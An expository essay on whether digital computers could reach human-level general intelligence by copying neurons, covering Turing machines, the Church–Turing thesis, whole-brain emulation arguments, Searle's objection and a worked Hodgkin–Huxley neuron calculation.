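# Can computation produce human-level general intelligence? The arguments from replicating neurons

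## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks humans can, at about human level. Computer scientists, neuroscientists and philosophers of mind disagree about whether a digital computer could ever be such a machine, and much of the dispute is about brain cells. One side argues that the brain is a physical object and that a computer can calculate what physical objects do, so a computer can do what a brain does. The other side replies that neurons do something no computation can reproduce, and that a machine that only computes will always lack part of what makes people intelligent.

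The second position has careful defenders, including the philosopher Jack Copeland. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, he argues that nothing known rules out a brain that computes more than any digital computer could, even one with unlimited time and memory, though he does not claim that the brain has this power. He objects that many writers believe the British mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine could outdo a digital computer, when Turing neither proved nor claimed this.

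### What counts as general intelligence

Definitions of AGI differ considerably. Some require the ability of an ordinary adult, others that of the best specialist in every field. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires the system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some definitions include physical work, while others cover only what a person could do from a desk. A few also consider how the system acquired its abilities, for instance how many examples it needs before it can play an unfamiliar game.

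Whether AGI is impossible depends on how it is defined. If someone showed that no computer could control a hand as deftly as a human nervous system does, that would rule out AGI under definitions that include plumbing and surgery, but not under definitions limited to desk work. A proof that no computer can solve every mathematical problem would not rule out AGI under any of these definitions, because no human can do that either. Human level across the range of intellectual tasks is an intermediate standard. It doesn't require a machine to surpass everyone, have a body or be a copy of a particular person.

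The question here is about what a system can do, and the standard also does not mention consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a study led from Google DeepMind, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, so that a system might have one without the other. They also argue that the features used to identify consciousness in theories of it overlap heavily with those needed for general intelligence, in which case the two might arrive together. They describe that part of their work as speculative and highly contested.

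### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branches called dendrites that receive and combine incoming signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries the output. When the combined input raises the voltage across the cell's membrane enough, the neuron produces a spike (also called an action potential), an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell either more or less likely to spike. Synapses also grow stronger or weaker with use, and most neuroscientists think that much of learning consists of these changes.

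The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have reconstructed in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than four thousand synapses per neuron. The number of neurons alone explains little about intelligence, though, since the same report estimates that elephants have 257 billion, about three times as many as humans.

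### Turing machines

The standard account of what a computer can do starts from the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares, and a head that stands over one square at a time. Each square holds one symbol or is blank. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, which serve as a small working memory. Its program is a finite list of instructions of this form: if the machine is in a certain state and the head is over a certain symbol, write a symbol, go into a state (perhaps the same one), and then either move one square or halt.

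Six instructions are enough for a machine that adds one to a binary number:

| State | Symbol under the head | Write | Then | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | move right | A |
| A | 1 | 1 | move right | A |
| A | blank | blank | move left | B |
| B | 1 | 0 | move left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | halt | B |
| B | blank | 1 | halt | B |

Suppose the tape holds 1011, which is eleven in binary, and the head starts over the leftmost digit in state A. It moves right over the four digits without changing them, reaches a blank square, and steps back in state B. The head is now over the last 1. It writes 0 and moves left, does the same to the next 1, then changes the 0 it reaches to 1 and halts. After eight steps, the tape holds 1100, which is twelve. Someone who had never learned arithmetic could do the same with a pencil by looking up one row at a time.

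One can also write a table like this as a string of symbols and put it on a tape. Turing showed that a single machine, the universal Turing machine, can read any other Turing machine's table from its tape and behave exactly as that machine would. This is the principle of the stored program, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as "a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern electronic digital computer". A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can compute whatever any Turing machine can. An ordinary laptop would be Turing-complete if its memory were unlimited. As Copeland points out, a Turing machine can compute more than a real supercomputer despite its crude operations, because the supercomputer's memory is also finite.

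Turing-completeness implies less than people often assume. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard computer can compute any rule-governed function "given only the right program, a large enough memory and sufficient time". But a computation may need more time than the universe has had, and the right program may exist mathematically, as one finite string among infinitely many, without anybody having a way to find it. Learning doesn't remove these limits, since a learning procedure is itself a program. A Turing-complete machine can run one that somebody has written, but the procedure may not learn anything useful from the available data. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* objects to the Churchlands' sentence even with its conditions, because Turing's results cover only the functions that Turing machines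 can compute, not every function that follows some rule.

Brains also differ from Turing machines in how they receive input. A Turing machine gets all its input before it starts, whereas a brain keeps receiving input as it works. *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, by Copeland and Sylvan, examines Turing machines that can also receive input while they run. If such a machine halts, it has received only finitely many symbols, and a universal Turing machine given those symbols at the start could produce the same result. This argument fails only for a machine that runs for ever on an uncomputable stream of input. Human lives are finite, so continuing input does not by itself enable a person to compute more than a Turing machine can, at least if the senses deliver a finite amount of information. If sensory signals carried exact real numbers, that would amount to hypercomputation, a hypothetical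 kind of computing that exceeds what any Turing machine can do.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936, is that a Turing machine can calculate anything that can be calculated by a step-by-step procedure. A "procedure" here is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without any insight, to reach the answer in finitely many steps. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and the thesis is about what such a person could work out by rote.

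The evidence for the thesis is strong. Logicians have tried to define step-by-step calculation in many ways, and every definition has picked out the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the agreement might reflect a shared mistake, but Turing also argued from first principles. A human clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, can take in only so many squares at a glance, and needs only finitely many states of mind. A Turing machine can match each of these features, so it can calculate anything the clerk can. Kurt Gödel doubted the premise about states of mind, arguing that a mind keeps developing and its states might multiply without limit. Turing himself thought every argument for the thesis rested in the end on intuition, but logicians accept it almost universally.

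None of this shows what a brain can do when it is not following rules with a pencil. In *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, Piccinini (2011) separates the mathematical thesis, which the original arguments support, from the claim that physical systems are computable too. He defends a modest version of the second claim.

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics, that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite system that could physically exist. He pointed out that the principle is false of Turing machines, because they work in discrete steps, while a system's possible states in classical physics form a continuum. He stated it instead for a universal quantum computer, which he introduced in the same paper, and asserted without proof that this machine would satisfy it. In *Quantized*, the physicist Michael Nielsen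 argues that one could hope to deduce the principle from physical laws, which no one can do for Turing's informal arguments. Nielsen suggests replacing the demand for perfect simulation with approximation as close as one likes. He adds that quantum computers do not enlarge the class of processes that a computer can simulate in principle, but make some simulations fast enough to be practical.

If we replace perfect simulation with approximation, and the quantum Turing machine with an ordinary one, we get the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy. (Philosophers also call a version of it the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, because Stephen Wolfram published a similar claim in 1985.) The argument from physics to AGI usually relies on this thesis, which is a conjecture. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say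 about the simulation hypothesis*, also uses it to link computer science and physics when he asks whether our universe could be a simulation.

There are decent reasons to believe the thesis. Scientists routinely compute approximate solutions to the equations that govern ordinary matter. The logician Robin Gandy proved in 1980 that a Turing machine can reproduce any device that meets four general conditions, which include a minimum size for its parts and a maximum speed for its signals. But the proof covers only devices that work in discrete steps, and not even all of those. István Németi and his colleagues have described a computer that would use the effect of gravity on time to find out whether a program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do in general. They maintain that their design conflicts with no accepted scientific principle. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards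 showed in 1981 that a system obeying the wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. No one knows whether those starting conditions can occur in nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the truth of the thesis as an open question.

The thesis covers every physical system, but the case for AGI needs it to hold only for brains. Neurons could still be computable even if the thesis failed near a black hole. But a supporter of AGI cannot treat the thesis as a theorem, because Copeland and Sylvan are right that what physical systems can compute is an empirical question. They think the brain might turn out to compute things a Turing machine can't. Current physics leaves that possibility open, but this isn't evidence that neurons actually do so.

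### Simulation and emulation

Writers on these theses use "simulate" loosely, for any calculation of what a system will do. Researchers who model brains need to distinguish simulation from emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a definition that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave in 2008, count a model as a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it reproduces the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal steps at a chosen level of detail. An emulation at the level of spikes, for example, can leave out individual molecules, but only experiments can show whether it will still match the brain's outputs.

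Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but it is still a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the actual memory, or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it.

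Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how accurate it is, meaning how closely its predictions match the animal. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models that include at least 90 percent of the neurons. AGI as defined above does not strictly require an emulation, accurate or not, because a machine could do what people do by some method that no brain uses. Emulation matters to the argument because it offers a route to AGI that does not require anyone to understand intelligence first.

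### Four ways to resist a computer

The claim that a computer cannot reproduce what neurons do can have four meanings, with very different consequences.

The process might be uncomputable, meaning that no Turing machine could carry it out, however much time and memory it had. Mathematics has many examples of uncomputable things. There are more real numbers than possible programs, so most real numbers have no program that prints their digits. The best-known uncomputable task is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that a program H could always do this. One could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore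 stops if H says it won't and runs forever if H says it will stop. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. If human intelligence depended on an uncomputable process, and no computable process could do the same work, AGI on a digital computer would be impossible in the strict sense.

A process can also be computable and yet intractable, because the number of steps grows too fast for any real machine. For example, one way to check whether a logical formula is always true is to try every combination of true and false for its parts, and n parts give 2ⁿ combinations. For 100 parts, a machine that checked a billion combinations each second would need about forty trillion years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) uses everyday devices to distinguish practical limits from limits in principle. A supercomputer can finish in minutes what would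 take a laptop decades, whereas a pocket calculator cannot do some things even in principle. Many computer scientists have assumed that a Turing machine is never drastically slower than other physical devices. In the computer scientist Andrew Yao's 2003 version, if some device solves a problem in time T, a Turing machine can solve it in time Tᵏ for some fixed k. Quantum computers may be counterexamples, but researchers still disagree. If the brain had a comparable advantage, a digital copy might be possible in theory but too slow to be useful, and a different kind of hardware might be needed.

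A more mundane obstacle is that nobody may know the right equations for a process, or the numbers to put into them, even if the process is computable and computers are powerful enough to simulate it. Brain modelling faces this obstacle now. Zanichelli and colleagues report that more than one setting of a model's parameters often fits the same recordings of neural activity. A central unresolved question, they write, is which biological details an emulation needs. The candidates they list include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and chemicals that alter how neurons respond. These gaps in neuroscience could delay brain emulation for many decades, but the delay would not be evidence that computers lack some power that neurons have.

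The remaining objection is that even a computer that reproduced everything the neurons do would not really think, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Simulation does not reproduce wetness, but it does reproduce some other properties. When a program multiplies two numbers, the answer is a real product, and when it finds a proof, mathematicians can check and use it. The definition of AGI concerns which tasks a machine can do, so a copy that did them all would satisfy it. The storm comparison is a stronger argument against the claim that the copy would be conscious, because experience may depend on something other than performance. Someone who insists that intelligence requires consciousness can still deny that the copy would be an AGI, but they have then changed the definition and have not identified a task at which the copy would fail.

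## The argument that copying a brain's neurons would be enough

Human brains already do everything the definition of AGI demands, so one way to argue that a computer could do it too is to argue that a computer could copy a brain. The argument has four premises:

1. The brain produces human intelligence.
2. What a brain does depends only on its neurons and their physical surroundings, which include the brain's other cells, the chemicals between cells and the signals that arrive from the body.
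3. For every neuron, and for everything in its surroundings that matters, there is a computable model that matches it closely enough.
4. A digital computer with enough time and memory can run all these models together.

If the premises are true, some program does what a human brain does. A computer that ran it, with suitable connections for input and output, would be an AGI.

A copy is close enough for the argument if it reproduces what philosophers call a type, such as a working human mind, even if it doesn't reproduce a token, such as the exact future of one particular person. A copy of a chess player's brain has to play about as well as she does, but it doesn't have to choose the same moves she would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies a similar standard even to the copy of a particular brain. Noise or chaos may make the copy behave differently from the original,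 as long as its behavior stays within the range expected of the original under the same disturbances.

Opponents attack different premises. A dualist who thinks that a nonphysical mind moves matter in the brain will say that premise 2 leaves out a cause. The objections from continuous values and from chaos both target premise 3. A digital model stores voltages only to a limited number of digits, and in a chaotic system a tiny error can grow until the model no longer resembles the brain. The chemistry of cells adds to what must be modeled and to the computation required. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that mathematics cannot model a system as complex as the brain, which directly contradicts premise 3. Premise 3 only requires that the right models exist, so it is compatible with the milder worry that nobody will ever find them.

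The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue that human mathematicians can do something no Turing machine can. If they are right, the conclusion of the neuron-copying argument is false, so at least one of its premises must be false too, but the theorem doesn't show which. Penrose rejects premise 3 because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

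Premise 4 is the least controversial. Sandberg and Bostrom write a system's state at time t as x(t) and its next state as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input and f is the rule for how the system changes. For a brain, x(t) is a long list of the states of each neuron and its surroundings, and much of each neuron's input is the output of other neurons. A program can go through the list one entry at a time, calculate every new state from the old ones, and then replace the whole list at once. Real neurons work simultaneously, but the program gets the same result more slowly, because no new state affects another until the next step. If every entry's rule is computable, so is the rule for the whole list. Small errors in single neurons could still add up across billions of them, so the models in premise 3 have to be accurate enough for the whole network, not just for isolated cells.

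### Replacing neurons one at a time

In the best-known version of the argument, a robot surgeon gradually replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation. The roboticist Hans Moravec tells the story in the second person in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, placing the reader in an operating room with the surgeon and a dormant computer that could match a human being. He writes that readers may treat this as a thought experiment, but he regards it as a real and highly desirable possibility. An online description, *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, gives the steps. The surgeon's hand branches repeatedly until it ends in billions of microscopic fingers. While the patient sits awake, the fingers expose some of the brain's cells and monitor their electrical and chemical activity. Once the robot's computer has worked out what the cells are doing, it simulates them. The surgeon then removes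 the cells, connects the remaining tissue to the simulation, and continues layer by layer until the skull is empty.

Suppose a surgeon replaces one neuron with a device that receives the same signals as the neuron did and sends out the same signals at the same moments. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and so do the muscles that the brain controls. The surgeon then replaces a second neuron, and a third. After some 86 billion operations, no neurons are left, and the patient still talks, plans and solves problems as well as ever.

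This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that a device could replace each neuron but insists that the whole brain would lose some further ability. If every signal stays the same, the patient never starts to fail at tasks. But the story assumes premise 3 without proving it. "The same signals" has to cover every way a neuron affects its surroundings, including the chemicals it releases and the slow strengthening and weakening of its synapses. And if each device is slightly wrong, a billion replacements might have a noticeable effect even if one doesn't.

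The device also need not be digital. If it worked by some process that a Turing machine can't reproduce, the story would show that intelligence doesn't require living cells, but not that computation is enough to produce it. The story supports AGI on a digital computer only if each device runs a program.

### Emulating the whole brain

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, contrasts gradual replacement with scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, is about the second method. The idea is to scan one particular brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original.

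Sandberg and Bostrom's central hypothesis is that nobody has to understand how the brain works as a whole to copy one. The builders would need a database of all the necessary low-level facts, such as which cells connect to which, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that someone could know all this and still have no idea how the parts produce intelligence.

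The plan depends on choosing the right level of detail. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and how the processor changes them, but not the electronics. This works because engineers designed the old computer so that small variations in voltage would not affect the bits. Nobody designed the brain that way, and it may not have a level of detail below which everything can be left out as safely. If it doesn't, the emulation would have to include more of the chemistry and would need more computing power, but this alone would not make it impossible.

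A scanned brain also loses the working body and the rest of the living brain, which Moravec's patient keeps until the last stage. The emulation needs a robot or another simulation to provide a substitute for the body's signals. However, it can run slowly if its surroundings run slowly too, whereas a device inside a living brain has to keep up with the cells around it.

Philosophers usually discuss the case for emulation in the form David Chalmers gave it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that emulating it would produce AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that there will be AI within centuries unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

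He defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, and he thinks that every organ of the body appears to fit that definition. He argues that we will be able to emulate the brain because microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes and because science is progressing steadily. This forecast is a stronger claim than the question of possibility requires. Someone could reject it because they think brains are too hard to scan, and still accept that a program with human-level intelligence could exist.

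Chalmers says the most important remaining way to resist the argument is a strong form of dualism. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for nonphysical processes that affect the brain and can't be emulated, but he doesn't consider the matter settled. His reply to Lucas, Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is that an AI doesn't have to be a computational system, so if brains exploit special quantum processes, engineers could build artificial systems that exploit them too. This reply is less useful here because it defends his conclusion about machines in general but gives up the claim that a digital computer could produce human-level intelligence.

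### What the Church–Turing thesis does not prove

Defenders of premise 3 sometimes argue that the brain is a mechanism and that, according to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever is computable, so a Turing machine can do whatever the brain does. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, follows Copeland in calling this the Church–Turing fallacy. The thesis covers only what someone can calculate by a step-by-step procedure. It doesn't show that what the brain does is computable in that sense, so applying it to the brain requires a separate argument. Pointing out that the brain is a mechanism isn't enough, because a stomach is also a mechanism and Piccinini doesn't think that stomachs compute anything.

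Perhaps the earliest example Piccinini finds is from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1951 that a finite network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Piccinini replies that if such a description means a step-by-step procedure, the argument assumes that neural activity is a computation, so it cannot be evidence for that claim.

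Critics of AI also argue this way. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the brain's operations, because a computer can simulate anything that can be characterised precisely enough as a set of steps. His opponents in this debate would dispute that the brain's operations can be characterised this way.

Sandberg and Bostrom avoid the fallacy by relying openly on the physical Church–Turing thesis, which does apply to brains if it is true. Chalmers's claim about microphysics is of the same kind. Piccinini objects to the boldest version of that thesis, on which every function a physical system generates is Turing-computable. He argues that any genuinely random process refutes it, since no Turing machine can be relied on to generate the same random sequence. He also argues that it would make trivial the theory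 that computation explains our mental capacities, known as computationalism, because it would apply to every physical object equally.

Neither objection weakens the replication argument much. Because neurons behave partly at random, a program can't reproduce the exact sequence of events in a particular brain. But it can generate a different sequence with practically the same statistics, and there is no evidence that intelligence depends on the difference. The argument also doesn't assume computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation. A computer can calculate a planet's path even though the planet calculates nothing, and it could calculate a neuron's behavior in the same way.

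The argument does require approximation, which Piccinini treats as a separate question. Scientists can build a computer model of a system if they know the equations that describe it and numerical methods that approximate those equations. How good the model is depends on the system and on what one wants from the model. He thinks it is far from true that every physical system passes a demanding test. For example, a model can track a chaotic system only for a short time. Premise 3 is therefore an empirical claim about neurons and about how much accuracy intelligence needs. Piccinini's view favours the premise on one point, because he sees little reason to believe that neural mechanisms have access to the exotic kinds of spacetime that some hypercomputer designs rely on.

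### If neurons cannot be copied

If neurons involve some process that no program can reproduce, premise 3 is false and the replication argument fails. AGI may still be possible by another method, because the premises are meant to be sufficient for AGI and the argument doesn't show that they are necessary. Similarly, two programs can sort the same list of names by quite different steps and produce the same result.

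The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that AGI aims to create something functionally equivalent to the brain, not to recreate the brain. He is responding to Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that emulating the brain in software is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. In his view, emulation might be one way to reach that goal, but anyone who claims that neural structure is essential has to argue for it. He adds that there is no generic human brain to copy. Human intelligence covers a range, as his colleague Stuart Shapiro observed to him, and a machine only has to fall within it.

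Chalmers lists three other routes: writing the program directly, machine learning, and artificial evolution, in which programs vary and the better ones survive. He doubts only that direct programming will succeed. He also argues that because natural evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He allows that evolution may have needed enormous luck. The argument has a further gap when applied to digital computers, because evolution built human intelligence out of neurons, and if neurons have some uncomputable power, a programmer could not use it.

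An opponent might therefore argue that AGI is impossible because a program can't copy some process in neurons. The opponent would also have to show that people rely on that process for some intellectual task, and that no computable process could do the task at about human level. For example, neurons burn glucose and programs don't, but a machine doesn't have to burn glucose to prove a theorem.

Conversely, if a program unlike any brain did everything people can do, it would show that AGI is possible, but neuroscientists could still disagree about whether neurons are computable.

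### The simulated storm

Searle grants that computers can simulate brains, just as they can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, but he denies that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He argues that programs consist of formal rules for handling symbols, and that symbols don't acquire meaning from rules alone. In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, he imagines following a program for understanding Chinese step by step without understanding a word of the language. Similarly, a computer that simulates a storm doesn't produce one. Searle's objection is to the step from "this program does what a brain does" to "this program is intelligent", rather than to any of the four premises.

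How much the hurricane comparison proves depends on what the simulated process is supposed to produce. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, agrees that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet outside the simulation, but he argues that simulating an informational process is a way of carrying it out. A program that composes in the style of Bach really does write music, good or bad. He quotes the computational linguist William Woods, who says that "computers really do parse sentences," in contrast to simulations of weather or of population biology, where no animals die.

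A simulated storm gets no one wet, but a proof written by an emulated brain is a real proof, because a proof is a pattern of symbols that a screen can show as well as paper can. The same is true of plans. If an emulated planner works out how to evacuate a town, drivers can follow its routes. Even the storm simulation produces a real forecast. The comparison with a storm is stronger for physical work. An emulated surgeon can't cut anything until someone connects the program to a robot, although the signals that guide the robot's hand are also information.

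Rapaport claims that a computer simulation of cognition is itself cognition. He quotes the psychologist Shimon Edelman in support, but Edelman says only that if the mind is a computational entity, simulating the relevant computations would fully replicate its function. Searle rejects the idea that a mind is a program, so this won't persuade him. Examples of parsing and arithmetic can't settle the matter either, because they concern outputs and not experience. Chalmers sets the dispute aside by stipulating that intelligence is measured by a system's behaviour. He separately claims that duplicating a person's internal computational structure would also duplicate the important inner aspects of the mind.

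Theories of consciousness disagree about whether an emulated brain would be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues sort them by whether they tie consciousness to behaviour, computation, the system's physical cause-and-effect structure, the living organism, or the organism together with its environment. An accurate emulation would match a brain's behaviour and computations, but the chips running it would have a different physical structure and would not be alive. If consciousness depends on physical structure or on being alive, the emulation could find a correct proof without experiencing anything.

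## How the electrical behaviour of a neuron is computed

The replication argument requires a computable model of each neuron that matches the cell closely enough. In 1952, the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published the basic model of a neuron's electrical activity, a set of equations for the spike. They worked on the squid's giant axon, a fibre about half a millimetre thick, which is wide enough to insert an electrode into. Neuroscientists still use their method to model whole neurons. They measure how each type of current depends on voltage, fit equations to the measurements, and use a computer to calculate the combined effect of the currents.

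### The Hodgkin–Huxley model

A neuron's membrane separates two salty solutions, with more sodium outside and more potassium inside. At rest, the inside is about 70 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside. The membrane stores charge as a capacitor does, so its voltage changes whenever more charge flows in than out. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, divided the flow of ions into a sodium current, a potassium current and a small leak. In modern notation, their equation is:

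C · dV/dt = I − gNa · m³h · (V − ENa) − gK · n⁴ · (V − EK) − gL · (V − EL)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacitance, and I is any current that an experimenter injects. The other three terms are the sodium, potassium and leak currents. Each of these currents is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions pass, multiplied by the difference between V and the voltage at which that current would stop (ENa, EK or EL). The leak conductance gL is constant, while gNa and gK are the maximum values of the sodium and potassium conductances.

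The letters m, h and n stand for numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of the maximum conductance is available. The usual way to picture them is as gates in the channels through which ions cross the membrane. A sodium channel has three m gates and one h gate and conducts only when all four are open, so the open fraction of the channels is m³h. A potassium channel has four n gates, which gives n⁴. Individual gates open and close at random, but the equations follow the average over a large number of them. For the m gates, the equation is:

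dm/dt = αm · (1 − m) − βm · m

Here αm is the rate at which closed gates open, and βm is the rate at which open gates close. The h and n gates obey equations of the same form. All six rates depend only on the voltage. The University of St Andrews' *Building Equations to Produce an Action Potential* gives these rates for a membrane that rests at −70 mV. The last column below is α/(α + β), the fraction of gates open when opening and closing balance.

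| Gate | Opening rate α (per ms) | Closing rate β (per ms) | Fraction open at rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.1(V + 45) / (1 − exp(−(V + 45)/10)) | 4 exp(−(V + 70)/18) | 0.053 |
| h | 0.07 exp(−(V + 70)/20) | 1 / (1 + exp(−(V + 40)/10)) | 0.596 |
| n | 0.01(V + 60) / (1 − exp(−(V + 60)/10)) | 0.125 exp(−(V + 70)/80) | 0.318 |

A spike happens because the gates respond at different speeds. Suppose the voltage jumps to −30 mV. m rises towards 0.82 and covers almost two thirds of the distance in 0.4 milliseconds. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage, which opens more m gates. Meanwhile h falls towards 0.01 and n rises towards 0.81, but they take about 1.4 and 2.6 milliseconds to cover the same share of the distance. So shortly after the voltage shoots up, the sodium channels shut and potassium flows out, which brings the voltage back down.

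### One step of the calculation

A program runs the model by advancing time in small steps and calculating the new voltage and gate values at each step. The standard constants are a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, maximum conductances of 120 for sodium and 36 for potassium, and a leak conductance of 0.3, with all three conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre. For a resting potential of −70 mV, the reversal potentials are +45 mV for sodium (ENa), −82 mV for potassium (EK) and −59.4 mV for the leak (EL).

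At rest, n⁴ is about 0.01, so the potassium conductance is 0.367. Multiplying this by the 12 mV between −70 and −82 gives an outward current of 4.40 microamps per square centimetre. The sodium conductance is only 0.0106, but V is 115 mV away from ENa, which gives an inward current of 1.22. The leak adds another 3.18 inward. The inward and outward currents cancel, so the voltage stays constant.

If a steady current of 10 microamps per square centimetre is now injected, the other currents still cancel at first, so dV/dt is 10 divided by the capacitance of 1, or 10 mV per millisecond. A step of 0.01 milliseconds therefore raises the voltage by 0.1 mV, from −70 to −69.9 mV. The gates don't move during this step because they were in balance at the old voltage.

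For the second step, the program puts −69.9 mV into the table. The opening rate αm rises from 0.2236 to 0.2251 and the closing rate βm falls from 4 to 3.978, so m grows by about 0.00003. The ion currents no longer cancel and carry a net 0.07 microamps outward, so the voltage rises slightly less than before, to −69.8007 mV. After a few hundred such steps, the model produces a spike.

Hodgkin and Huxley did these calculations on a hand-operated calculator, which took about three weeks. Each step followed nine instructions, which included estimating the new voltage and n, calculating how fast n was changing, and correcting the estimate until successive values agreed. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any rote procedure like this one, but whether the axon itself is computable depends on how well the calculated voltages match the measured ones.

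Hodgkin and Huxley fitted the equations to voltage-clamp experiments, in which an electronic circuit held the voltage constant while they measured the current. They used no spikes in the fitting. They then used the equations to calculate what would happen with the clamp off. The calculated spikes had roughly the right height, shape and duration. It took a voltage displacement of about 6 mV to set off a spike in the model, against about 8 mV in the experiments. For a short time after a spike, the model could not produce another, as in a real axon.

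To calculate a spike travelling along the axon, Hodgkin and Huxley guessed its speed and solved the equations. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity instead of returning to rest, so they adjusted the speed and tried again. They arrived at 18.8 metres per second for a fibre in which they had measured 21.2 metres per second.

The remaining errors were mostly in the details. The calculated peaks were too sharp, and the model predicted too little sodium exchange and too much potassium exchange during a spike. Hodgkin and Huxley accepted some of the inaccuracy deliberately. They noted that a fifth or sixth power of n might have fitted the potassium data better than the fourth, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

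They also warned that their physical picture of the membrane was probably wrong. The historical review *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their 1952 papers mentions ion channels. The equations still predicted spikes well, which is some evidence that a model of a neuron's voltage can leave out a lot of molecular detail.

### From a patch of membrane to a branching cell

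The calculation above treats the voltage as the same everywhere, which isn't true of a neuron with long, thin branches. A signal loses strength as it travels from the tip of a dendrite to the cell body. In 1959 the American neuroscientist Wilfrid Rall began to analyse this loss with the mathematics that Victorian engineers had used for undersea telegraph cables. In a long dendrite without voltage-dependent channels, a steady voltage falls to 37 percent of its value over a distance called the length constant, which depends on the branch's thickness and electrical resistance. With typical values, a dendrite one micrometre thick has a length constant of about 0.6 millimetres, and the dendrites of large cortical cells can be longer than that.

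Modellers can solve Rall's cable equation by hand for simple shapes. For realistic trees with many kinds of channel, they use a method Rall introduced in 1964 and cut the cell into short pieces called compartments. Each compartment is small enough that its voltage is nearly uniform, so it gets its own version of the Hodgkin–Huxley equation, with an extra term for the current from its neighbours. If one compartment is at −60 mV and the next at −70 mV, and the conductance between them is 2 nanosiemens, 20 picoamps flow from the first to the second. Each synapse adds another term to its compartment's equation, for the current through a conductance that rises when a spike arrives and then fades over a few milliseconds or longer.

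A biophysical model is a set of equations for the currents and voltages in each part of a neuron. One widely used example, which Etay Hay and colleagues published in 2011, represents a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the most common neurons in the cortex, and those in layer 5 are among the largest. When run in the form described below, the model has 639 compartments, with up to 12 types of ion channel in each. Every compartment has a voltage and a set of gates, so the program has to update thousands of coupled equations at each time step. No one can solve these equations with a formula, but each step requires only arithmetic of the kind worked through above.

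### Fitting a model to a real cell

A microscope can show a neuron's shape, but not how its channels behave. To measure that, experimenters usually block some of the currents with drugs, clamp the voltage at a series of levels, and fit curves to the remaining current, according to lecture notes from the University of Nottingham. The original constants are of limited use here because cortical neurons have many types of channel, and the constants describe only one type of sodium channel and one type of potassium channel, as a textbook from EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, explains.

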